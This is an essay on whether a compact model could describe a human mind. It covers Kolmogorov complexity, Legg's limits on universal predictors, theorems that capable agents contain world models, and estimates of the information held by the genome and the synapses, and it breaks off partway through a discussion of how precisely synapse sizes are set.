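# Whether a small model could describe a human mind: compact world models and the scale of stored knowledge

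## What it would mean for a mind to have a small description

A world model is information inside an agent (a person, animal, robot or computer program) that lets the agent or an observer predict what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own actions. Psychologists have used the idea since the 1940s to explain how people plan, and AI researchers now try to build world models into machines or find them in existing ones. Many accounts add that the model is much smaller than the world it represents. But people also have an enormous amount of particular knowledge, such as faces, words, street names and the way a certain door sticks in wet weather. Much of it cannot be read off the brain or put into words. Whether a small model could describe a human mind, including all this knowledge, depends partly on facts about brains and behaviour and partly on what "small" means and what it is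 measured against.

### From Craik to present-day AI

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. On his account, a person who reasons first translates an outside process into symbols, which may be words, numbers or patterns of nervous activity. The person then infers other symbols from these and translates the result back into an expectation or an act. An engineer can work out this way whether a bridge will bear a train, without building several and sending a train over each.

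Craik used "model" to mean a physical system with the same "relation-structure" as the process it imitates, which means that its parts affect one another in the same pattern, at least in the respects that matter at the time. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it adds together oscillations of several frequencies, and the sum follows the water level at a given place. Craik expected any such model to break down somewhere, since it is a different thing from its target. It is useful because it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real process, as a ship's model in a tank is cheaper than an ocean liner. Craik called models "small-scale" only in this sense. He did not count the information in them, so the phrase leaves open whether a mind's model also contains little information.

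Early AI researchers wrote their world models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used a built-in model of blocks on a table to answer questions about them. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) recounts that such models failed in more realistic settings, and that by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, saying that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they could learn an internal approximation of their surroundings from experience.

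People now use the term "world model" in several ways. Google's Project Genie, described in a 2026 Mint feature, turns a picture or a line of text into a scene that a user can explore. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants a more abstract model that would let a machine plan without picturing every second of the day. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that language models already contain a world model, because nothing else would let them compress so much text. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), also centres on compression. It defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from state to state, which must be built with finite computing resources. The team concedes that researchers have not agreed on what the term means. Still, compression gives the word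 "small" a meaning that it did not have in Craik's book and that people can use in calculations.

### Bits and description length

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item among about a million. The description length of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces it exactly. Mathematicians also call this its Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrei Kolmogorov, who arrived at the idea in the 1960s independently of Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin. Chaitin's *Randomness and Mathematical Proof* (1975) illustrates it with two rows of twenty binary digits. One row repeats 01 ten times, so it is easy to continue. The other has no apparent pattern, and the only obvious way to communicate it is to list every digit.

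A larger example is a multiplication table for the numbers from 1 to 100, which has 10,000 entries. Listing them at about 13.3 bits each would take some 133,000 bits. One line of code can produce the same table by printing *i* × *j* for every row *i* and every column *j* from 1 to 100. In an ordinary programming language, that line is perhaps 50 characters, or 400 bits. Extending the table to 1,000 by 1,000 gives it a hundred times as many entries but adds only two characters to the program.

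Suppose a telephone directory lists 10,000 subscribers, each with a random seven-digit number. There are ten million possible numbers, so stating one takes log₂(10,000,000), or about 23.25 bits. The whole list takes a little over 232,000 bits, and almost certainly no rule shortens it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the general counting argument. Fewer than 2ᵐ programs are shorter than *m* bits, and each program prints at most one list. Programs that save 20 bits on the plain listing can therefore produce fewer than one in a million of the possible lists, and programs that save 100 bits can produce fewer than one in 10³⁰.

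The length of the shortest description depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, because a program written in one language can run in another with a translator added, and the translator's length does not grow with the data. That difference is small enough to ignore when the question is whether a mind takes thousands of bits or trillions. A more serious problem is that no program can calculate the description length of arbitrary data. Ordinary compression software gives only an upper limit, which a better method may lower. The digits of π, for example, look random, yet a short program can print them indefinitely. Finding a short program for something therefore proves that it has a short description, but failing to find one proves little unless there is an independent reason to think that no rule produced the data, as with numbers drawn by lot.

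In what follows, a model is compact if its description length is far below that of the things it models, or of the experience it learned from. Compactness is relative, so a compact model can still be large. According to Mint, the language models in Sutskever's argument compress the text of the internet into a few hundred gigabytes. That is small compared with the internet, but still more than a trillion bits.

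Most real data lie between the table and the directory. Suppose the telephone company uses only ten three-digit prefixes. A program can list the ten prefixes once, then record which prefix each subscriber has and the four random digits that follow. This reduces each number from 23.25 bits to about 16.6, and the whole list from 232,000 bits to about 166,000. For such cases in general, Grünwald and Vitányi split the description into a structural part, which serves as the model, and a random part, which supplies whatever the model leaves undetermined. The directory with prefixes has a very short model, but the model alone isn't enough to find any subscriber's number.

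Human knowledge seems to contain all of these. A person who can multiply doesn't need to remember 87 × 46. Vocabulary is more like the directory, since nothing about a dog tells you that it is called "dog" in English or "chien" in French. The past tenses of English verbs resemble the numbers with prefixes. A rule covers most of them, but a speaker has to learn "went" and "brought" one at a time. People disagree about the proportions, and about how much of what looks like a directory some undiscovered rule would produce.

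### Four things that might be small

Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and cognitive psychology, wrote in *The Psychology of Thinking* that a man, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple". Rich Sutton (2019) wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". These well-known remarks are about different things, though they seem to contradict each other. Calling a mind small could mean at least four things.

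One candidate is the starting point a newborn inherits, together with the learning rule that turns experience into knowledge. Sutton, a pioneer of AI that learns from reward, wants engineers to build in only general methods of search and learning, and to let those methods find everything else. The starting point could have a short description even if the adult mind does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) gives an extreme illustration. With unlimited computing power, a program of about 500 bits that stated the laws of physics might generate the whole universe and every brain in it. To print one particular brain, the program would also have to specify where in the universe that brain is, which takes vastly more bits. Similarly, a learning rule alone doesn't specify what a particular person has learned. If the rule leaves nothing to chance, it and a complete record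 of the person's experience together determine the learned content. A description of that content need be no longer than the two combined, though the record may be very long.

Another thing that might have a small description is the model a person uses at one moment. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell (2025) calls the models behind human understanding "compressed, simulatable", and gives the example of a photograph of a street scene with several people and a dog. A viewer can guess who belongs with whom, and what would happen if an approaching driver sounded the horn. Mitchell also describes the computer scientist Jacob Andreas's ranking of models by the questions they help a user answer. A look-up table gives only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun, and an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, shows where each will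 be tomorrow. A gravitational simulator can also show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Like the multiplication rule, the simulator computes its answers instead of storing each one, as a look-up table or telephone directory does. A viewer's model of the street scene can be small because it holds only a few people, a dog and a road, but the viewer builds it from a far larger stock of knowledge about dogs and drivers.

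A person's stock of facts is part of the learned content, which is everything the person has stored from experience, including skills, habits and memories of events. Sutton calls this content irredeemably complex. He argues that space, objects and other agents belong to an outside world of endless complexity, so any mind that captures them takes on some of that complexity. The telephone directory is a difficult example for anyone who claims that the learned content has a small description.

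Simon had in mind a different kind of description, one of behaviour that leaves out what the person knows. An ant crossing a beach traces an irregular path that is hard to describe, and Simon attributed the irregularity to the beach. An artificial ant with a few simple capacities, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round obstacles, might behave in much the same way. Simon then applied the claim to people, with two qualifications. He limited it to thinking, though he believed that it held for the whole person. And because people store a great deal of information, he proposed to count memory "less as part of the organism" than as part of the environment to which the organism adapts. What remains is a short account of how someone searches, chooses and recalls, without facts such as the name of the person's school.

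Simon and Sutton hardly disagree once memory is counted as part of the outside world, since both trace the complexity of thought to that world. Simon treats stored knowledge as outside the person, while Sutton keeps it inside the mind and tells engineers not to write it by hand. Many arguments about the simplicity of minds go wrong by overlooking that a person can learn by a short rule, store a vast amount of knowledge, and still reason, for a minute at a time, with a model of a few objects.

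### Size and legibility

A description is legible if a person can read, state or check it. This depends little on its length. A telephone directory is long but legible, because anyone can look up an entry and test it by dialling the number.

*AlgZoo* (2026) provides the opposite case. It is a collection of tiny neural networks from the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to explain the workings of AI systems. One network reads ten numbers in sequence and reports the position of the second largest, with 95.3% accuracy. It has 432 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At 32 bits each, they take up about 13,800 bits, roughly a seventeenth of the directory. The researchers worked out that some of the network's 16 internal units track the largest number so far, or the largest number with one left out, but they could not account for most of the other units.

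ARC has a strict standard for fully understanding a network. ARC must be able to deduce the network's accuracy from the parameters, without running it on examples, and the deduction may leave no more coincidences unexplained than training put there. As of January 2026, the largest network in the collection that ARC more or less understood in this sense had 32 parameters. ARC also designed a network by hand for the same ten-number task and could explain what its units do. This network was 99% accurate and easier to understand than the 16-unit network, even though it had 22 units.

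Even if people cannot say what they know, they do not necessarily know a great deal. And a compact model of a human mind, if one exists, might not help anyone learn how the mind works.

### Three positions

According to one view, the mind is essentially a compact model. A person has a limited number of principles about objects, people and causes, and derives most particular beliefs from them when needed. The particulars the person has to store add comparatively little to the description.

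The opposing view is that the mind consists mostly of particular facts, remembered cases, habits and heuristics, which are rules that give good answers in a limited range of cases without representing why those answers are right. People who hold this view can accept that general principles exist, but they deny that the principles explain much of what a mind does. They expect any program that reproduced a person to be very long, however cleverly somebody wrote it.

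Others hold that a small core works on a large store of knowledge, and Simon's proposal is an early version of this view. The full description of a person is then long, as it is for the directory with prefixes, but most of the length is in the store, and the part that learns and reasons has a short description. Unlike the other two positions, this one requires the core to be separable from the store, so that somebody could describe how a person reasons without listing what the person knows.

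## What theorems say about small predictors and necessary world models

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved limits on how short a good predictor can be and on how little a capable agent can know about its surroundings. The proofs concern idealised programs, not people. Two well-known results do not imply that the knowledge in a mind is small, although they seem to support the case for a compact human mind. The first is that a learner with a very short definition can in principle learn to predict anything that follows a rule. The second is that any sufficiently capable agent contains a world model.

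### An ideal predictor that nobody can run

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published an ideal method for predicting the next bit in a stream of zeros and ones from all the bits so far. It gives every program that could be producing the stream a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs whose output disagrees with the bits so far are discarded, and the probability of each possible next bit is proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that print it. If a 30-bit program and a 40-bit program both fit the record but disagree about the next bit, the 30-bit program has 1,024 times the weight. The method is an exact form of the old advice to prefer simple explanations. As Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the total weight of all the programs that print a given string is about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the string's description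 length.

Solomonoff's method takes a few sentences to state. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that it quickly learns to predict any computable sequence, meaning any sequence a program can generate. But no computer can run it. To weigh the programs, a computer would have to determine which will print another bit and which will run forever without printing one, and no general procedure can do that. Practical methods only approximate Solomonoff's. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a standard method of file compression, can learn some complex sequences but not others. The brevity of Solomonoff's method is therefore weak evidence about brains, which have to run whatever method they use.

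### Why a powerful predictor cannot be short

Legg asked whether a computable predictor could be both short and universal. He allowed predictors unlimited time, storage and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes. On these terms, a very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, no short program generates a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes its last mistake within the first million bits.

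However, a diagonal argument shows that no such predictor can learn every computable sequence. A program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each guess, producing a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. This program consists of the predictor plus a few instructions for flipping its answers, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

One simple predictor guesses 0 first and then repeats the last bit. An opponent can defeat it by always emitting the opposite of its guess. The opponent emits 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next. The opponent then emits 0, the predictor guesses 0, and the opponent emits 1. The result is the simple alternating sequence 101010…, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. A predictor that also starts with 0 and then guesses the reverse of the last bit would make only one mistake on this sequence, but the same method defeats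 it with 1111….

A longer program could hold both rules and follow whichever has made fewer mistakes, repeating the last bit when they are level. It learns both of those sequences. The opponent can still beat it:

| Step | "Repeat" rule | "Reverse" rule | Earlier mistakes (repeat, reverse) | Combined guess | Opponent emits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
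| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 3, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 3, 3 | 1 | 0 |

After the opening 1, the bits come in pairs: 00 11 00 11…. The longer predictor has learned more, and the sequence that defeats it is slightly more elaborate. Randomizing the guesses does not help, because the opponent can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and emit that one, leaving the predictor no better than chance.

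Legg's main theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a description of up to *n* bits must itself take at least *n* bits to describe, give or take a constant that depends on the programming language. This follows because, for any predictor, there is a sequence it cannot learn that takes only a few more bits to describe than the predictor does. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a description of up to *n* bits, the one it cannot learn must take more than *n* bits, so the predictor must take about that many too.

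Legg also proved that a predictor of little more than *n* bits is enough. It runs every program of up to *n* bits in parallel and predicts with one whose output matches the bits seen so far. Some of these programs eventually stop printing, and a predictor that waited for all of them could wait forever. Legg therefore includes in the predictor the number of programs that print indefinitely, so it can stop waiting once that many have produced the next bit. Storing this number takes just over *n* bits. For *n* = 1,000, the whole predictor is about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

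### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst case. Legg showed that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. Any process that a computer could simulate in practice meets that condition, so only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a long predictor. However, the short predictor is too slow to use in practice. After *n* bits it runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which by the hundredth bit comes to more than 10⁶⁰ steps. Counting running time as part of a predictor's complexity does not make short universal predictors possible, because flipping a bit takes almost no time and the diagonal argument still works.

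The theorem also sets no minimum for a human mind, because people lack the ability it describes. A short program can print the digits of π, but almost nobody shown a stretch from the middle could continue it. Someone who learns faces, grammar and neighbours' habits, but cannot predict countless sequences that short programs generate, might use a learning rule much shorter than the most complex thing they learn.

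Legg measured the size of the predictor's program but not what it has to remember, and that omission matters more for the dispute about stored knowledge. A program that looks for a repeating block and continues it might take only a few hundred bits. If the block is a million random bits long, the program can still learn the sequence, but from then on it needs access to all million bits to make its guesses. Legg's measure doesn't count this memory because the predictor receives the entire history again at every step. A person has no such record and must remember the block. A short learning rule can thus require a huge store of learned content, as one would expect if the mind were a small core working on a large store.

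### Short relative to what?

Description length also depends on what the reader of the description already has. A very short program can print all 1,048,576 strings of twenty bits by counting upwards. Printing only one of them, chosen at random, usually takes a longer program, because it needs about twenty bits to specify which string to print.

The 500-bit universe in *Complexity and Intelligence* is the same case on a larger scale. Picking out the Earth alone might take about as many bits as listing the positions of its atoms. Yudkowsky also imagines a program that runs an artificial evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner's shortest description is no longer than the program, however intricate the winner looks, because the program determines the outcome. A few million random changes to the winner's biology would make its description far longer without making it better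 at anything.

K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. A telephone directory needs a long description on its own, but almost none for someone who already has a copy. That person can specify a subscriber's number by its place in the list, which takes about 13 bits instead of 23. The description length of a mind also depends on y. Given a person's full experience and a deterministic learning rule, the learned content needs almost no further description. Given another adult who speaks the same language, it needs a much shorter description than it would alone, because the two share most of their vocabulary. With nothing given, the description has to include all the learned content. A claim that a mind has a small description is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies what is given.

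*Complexity and Intelligence* also warns that if a task requires a program of a certain size, it does not follow that a program of that size can do it. A program that decides, for every program up to a certain size, whether it will ever stop must itself be about that large. Yet Yudkowsky would "drop dead of shock" if a machine with 500 internal states managed this for all machines with up to 50. Legg's theorem similarly shows that great predictive power requires a long program, though most long programs predict nothing.

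### Regulators and robots without maps

The question of whether a capable agent must contain a world model is older than Legg's. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who studied control in animals and machines (cybernetics), published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A thermostat and a pilot holding a course are both regulators. If the slogan were true in the ordinary sense of "model", nothing could control its surroundings well without a model of them.

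*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker than their claim that every good regulator must be a model of its system. They showed that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, and they counted that rule as a model. But the rule may assign the same action to every state. If a greenhouse keeps an even temperature as long as the vents stay shut, the rule "keep the vents shut" regulates it perfectly, but nobody could use that rule to predict what opening a vent would do.

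Control theorists have a more exact result, the internal model principle, for a narrower class of systems. As Ruffini explains, a controller that reliably cancels a class of disturbances must contain a working copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a steady hum, for example, the controller needs something that oscillates at the hum's frequency. The classical proof covers only linear systems whose laws do not change over time, and extending it to other systems requires further assumptions.

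Ruffini's own repair uses description length. Ruffini counts a regulator as containing a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world, that is, if K(world | regulator) is less than K(world). The regulator's success is the number of bits by which it shortens the description of the world's output. If the output takes 1,000 bits to describe with the regulator off and 100 with it on, the saving is 900 bits. Ruffini then puts an upper limit on the probability of any proposed pair of world and regulator, given that output. The limit halves for each bit by which the information they share falls short of 900. A successful regulator that shares little information with the world is therefore improbable but not impossible. For example, the world might have an off switch, and a regulator of a few bits, which can hold only a few bits of information about anything,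 could switch it off however complex the world was.

Another 2025 paper, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, proves that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer may take the true environment as the content of those beliefs, but a simpler model might be more practical. On this account, the model depends partly on the observer, so a regulator has no single model whose size anyone could measure.

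In his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action, with no explicit representation of the world in between. A robot that steers away from a wall when its sensor reads "near", and towards it when the sensor reads "far", can follow the wall round a whole building without a map, because it can sense the wall whenever it needs to. Richens and colleagues think that later AI has largely supported Brooks's view, because agents trained without a separate world model now handle a wide range of tasks. However, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that Brooks was arguing against models that engineers write by hand. A successful agent might still have an implicit model that an observer could recover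 from its behaviour, though no separate part of the agent stores it.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove that general agents must have such a model. They assume a world with a finite number of states, in each of which the agent can choose from at least two actions. The probability of moving to each possible next state, called a transition probability, depends only on the current state and the action. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model, in this setting, is a list of approximate transition probabilities.

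The agent receives a goal and follows a policy, a rule that selects an action based on the goal and the history so far. Goals can be simple, such as reaching a given state next or eventually. They can also be sequences of such steps, or choices between sequences, where achieving either one is enough. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ limits its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to the given depth.

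The proof extracts a transition probability from the agent's choices in a series of bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes and swings shut afterwards. An observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can step left first and then see the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or step right first and then see it open more than *k* times in ten pushes. The first step commits the robot to one alternative, so the observer only needs to watch that step.

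With *k* = 2, the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 62% chance of opening more than twice, so a perfect robot steps right. With *k* = 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it steps left. The observer raises *k* from 0 until the robot switches. Here it switches at 3, which gives an estimate of 3 out of 10, or 30%. A less reliable robot might switch early or late, but only where the two alternatives are nearly equal. With δ = 0.4, it could switch at 2, which would give an estimate of 20%. The observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

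If *p* is the true probability, p̂ the estimate and *n* the depth of the goals, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the sticky door, with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101 (fifty pushes), the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. With goals a hundred times as deep, the error is below 1 point. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the standard for deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If the door falls off its hinges on one push in a thousand, the error at depth 101 can be nearly five times that probability, so the agent need not have learned that this can happen.

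The theorem also does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. A robot trying to open the door on its next move only has to choose the action most likely to open it. It will push instead of knock whether pushing has a 90% chance of working and knocking 10%, or pushing 30% and knocking 20%, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could extract them from such an agent's policy. The theorem therefore does not imply that Brooks's wall-follower, which reacts to each sensor reading as it comes, has a world model.

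They also tested the method on agents that broke the assumptions. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random movement through it. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them. But the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents improved, at about the theorem's worst-case rate. The result doesn't seem to depend on competence at every goal, at least in a world this small.

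### Whether the test goals assume the answer

One objection is that the goals seem chosen to produce the result. An agent that handles every bet about how often the door opens must, almost by definition, know how often it opens. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural, and a result in Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) strengthens the objection.

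Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, since an agent that decided every bet by coin toss would already do half as well as the best. The theorem also holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in, even if all states look the same. The agent can still win the bets because after the first step it can wander at random, and in a finite world with no deadline it will return to the door often enough. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, which it can work out from the probability with some arithmetic. Cifuentes concedes that an agent could achieve such a goal without knowing that it had. The result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the hidden state, and it might fail if delay were penalized.

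In the theorem's defence, the proof uses only a small set of goals, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets would also work. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches similar conclusions for agents whose regret is low only on average over a set of bets. But Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test, so how much of the world an agent must model depends on what it has to do. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents that can do only a limited range of things. A robot arm that can reliably carry out certain intentions, such as picking up a block within reach, must have a model of what happens when it does so, but it doesn't need a model of anything else. In the paper's tabletop robot experiments,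 a partial model of this kind also led to better plans than a full one.

Harwood and colleagues measure how much an agent needs to know for a single goal. They consider policies that assign one action to each state. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are mⁿ such policies. If every possible world is equally likely at the outset, each policy is best in an equal share of worlds, so learning which policy is best provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits about the world. For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full model of the same world contains 1,900 independent probabilities, so an agent can perform one task perfectly while knowing almost nothing else about the world.

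### What an agent has to remember

The original theorem takes the agent's policy as given, but two of the 2026 papers consider agents that must find out where they are and remember it. Suppose that an agent's memory is the same after two different histories, but a certain bet wins 80% of the time after one history and 20% after the other. The agent has to act the same way in both cases, so on average it wins half its bets when it could have won 80%. Nayebi generalises this example, proving that an agent with low regret cannot have the same memory after two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for agents that move between environments without being told which one they are in. If a place looks the same in two environments but requires different actions, the agent's memory there has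 to differ between them, though it can be the same if one action works in both.

This reasoning can be used to calculate how much knowledge must be stored. Suppose a courier explores a town, stops at the central junction, and only then receives one of 1,000 addresses. Each address was placed at random to the left or right of the junction when the town was built. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible towns, and any two of them differ in the side of at least one address. A courier who never turns the wrong way must therefore reach the junction with a different memory state for each town, which takes 1,000 bits. The learning rule may be a single line ("note the side of every address you pass"), but even a cleverer rule can't reduce the memory required.

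The result depends on the lots being random. If all the even numbers were on the left, the courier would need to remember only a few bits. The result also assumes that the courier has to rely on memory. With street signs at the junction, the courier could use the town itself as the model, as Brooks recommended.

### Whether the recovered model is compact

Like Legg's theorem, the theorem by Richens and colleagues sets a minimum on the length of a capable agent's description but no maximum. Their extraction method is a short program that takes a policy and returns a world model. A description of the policy, with that program attached, is therefore also a description of the model, so the policy cannot have a description much shorter than the model's. The policy's description could still be much longer, so the theorem doesn't show that a capable mind has a small description, even if its world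 model is small.

The minimum size depends on the world. In the 20-state example, the recovered model is a list of 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. If the states were places along a corridor and the actions moved the agent a fixed distance, a line or two of code could generate the list. If the probabilities were random, no description could be much shorter than the list itself. Harwood and colleagues treat every set of probabilities as equally likely, so nearly all the worlds they consider are of this random kind. The real world contains both regularities and arbitrary facts, such as telephone numbers, and the theorem doesn't establish how much of each there is.

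An agent can also be far more complex than the model recovered from it. A perfect agent need not be, since a short planning program and the transition probabilities are enough to reproduce its choices. But an agent that only has to keep its failure rate below some limit can choose arbitrarily between actions that are almost equally good. It might turn left after some histories and right after others, in a pattern that can't be described more briefly than by listing every case. A world with 20 states and 5 actions, where any move can lead to any state, has about 2 × 10²¹ possible histories of ten moves, so describing these arbitrary choices could take more bits than describing the agent's entire world model. People have many habits that make little difference to their success, and an exact description of a person would have to include them.

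The model also doesn't have to be a separate part of the agent. An agent could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every history and goal. The extraction method would work on it as well as on an agent that plans, even though the table contains no list of transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether they contain a separate model.

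The recovered list is legible in a limited sense, since anyone can look up how likely the door is to open. But the observer must already know what the states of the world are and be able to put the agent through a very large number of choices, about 100,000 for the 20-state world with fifty attempts per bet. Nayebi proves that even perfect transition probabilities do not in general determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. They also do not explain how the agent arrives at its choices, just as a table of answers would not explain the small network in *AlgZoo*.

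## How much information the genome, the synapses and memory tests point to

None of these theorems gives a figure for a human being. Biologists and psychologists have arrived at figures by measuring the length of the genome, which limits what a person inherits, by estimating how much the connections between brain cells could hold, and by testing how much people remember. The results range from a few kilobytes to more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes), mainly because the methods measure different things.

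### What the genome can pass on

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion bases, each one of four chemical units. Specifying one of four units takes two bits, so the whole sequence takes at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. People inherit two copies, but these are so alike that the second adds little information.

Much of the human genome is repetitive or has no known function. The mathematician Warren Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, notes that one short stretch of DNA occurs more than a million times and makes up about 11% of the genome. A lungfish's genome is about thirty times as long as a human's. Smith estimates that only about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins or regulates them, which leaves roughly 100 million bits.

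Smith then looked for a narrower bottleneck for this information and settled on the network of chemical reactions that controls a cell's growth. Anyone who knew how each chemical affects the others, and how much of each the fertilised egg contains, could in principle calculate how the whole body develops. Smith assumed 33,000 important chemicals, each directly influenced by two others, and allowed about 50 bits per chemical for the strengths of these effects and the starting amounts. The total is 2.4 million bits. A second version, which also counts the separate pieces that cells assemble into RNA, comes to 32 million.

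Finally, Smith divided both totals by 50, because human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98% similar. This gives 6 or 81 kilobytes for the "blueprint" of human intelligence, which Smith calls an upper limit on its description length. But the division removes everything that people share with chimpanzees, including most of the instructions for building a brain. The result is at best an estimate of K(human | chimpanzee), the length of a description of a human for a reader who already has a description of a chimpanzee. Even that estimate is shaky, because another of Smith's methods gives a larger one. Smith counted the roughly 40 million known differences between the two genomes, kept the 2% likely to matter and allowed 10 bits for each. This gives 8 million bits, which Smith reduces to between 2 and 4 million, at least three times the 81-kilobyte figure.

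A broader objection to every genome count is that DNA builds a brain only together with a living cell and the conditions in which an embryo develops. Smith gives the example of the virus ΦX-174, which has a genome of only 10,772 bits but can reproduce only by taking over the machinery of a bacterium. Human DNA likewise depends on a womb and on an egg cell that can already read it. Chance also affects how the brain grows, so even identical twins have differently wired brains. The 750 megabytes are therefore an upper limit on what DNA contributes to a newborn, and a full description of the newborn may need more. This objection matters less for describing how one person differs from another, since all human egg cells are much alike.

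The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (2019). Stating which of 100 billion neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits. Listing 10¹⁴ connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome has. A roundworm has only 302 neurons, and its 200-million-bit genome could easily list every connection between them. Human DNA can only contain rules for wiring the brain, a limit Zador called the genomic bottleneck. Many animals can walk, hunt or hide soon after birth, so short rules must be able to produce a good deal of competent behaviour.

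Alexei Koulakov, Zador and colleagues tested this on artificial networks in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024). They gave each unit of a large network a binary label, then trained a much smaller network to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two units it joins. The small network stood in for the genome. On some standard tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, a large network wired this way performed almost as well before any training of its own as a fully trained one, although the description of its wiring was several orders of magnitude shorter. These tasks are much simpler than most of what a person does in a day. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the number of connections in a network as a measure of the knowledge it stores.

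### What the synapses could hold

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another. Learning strengthens some synapses and weakens others, so neuroscientists usually look there for stored memories. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) estimates that a human brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and *Information storage in the brain* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴. Multiplying the number of synapses by the bits each can hold gives the brain's hardware capacity, the most information its physical parts could store.

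The best-known estimate of bits per synapse comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They studied how precisely a brain adjusts the strength of a synapse, using size as a stand-in for strength because the two are closely correlated. They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, from electron microscope images of very thin slices. The block was about six thousandths of a millimetre across and contained 449 synapses.

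In a few places, the same sending fibre had formed two synapses on the same branch of a receiving neuron. Both synapses had the same history of incoming signals and of activity on the receiving side. If experience sets the size of a synapse precisely, the two should match, and any difference between them measures the imprecision. Across 17 pairs from three rats, the sizes typically varied by only 8.3% around their average. Pairs on different branches matched no better than synapses picked at random.

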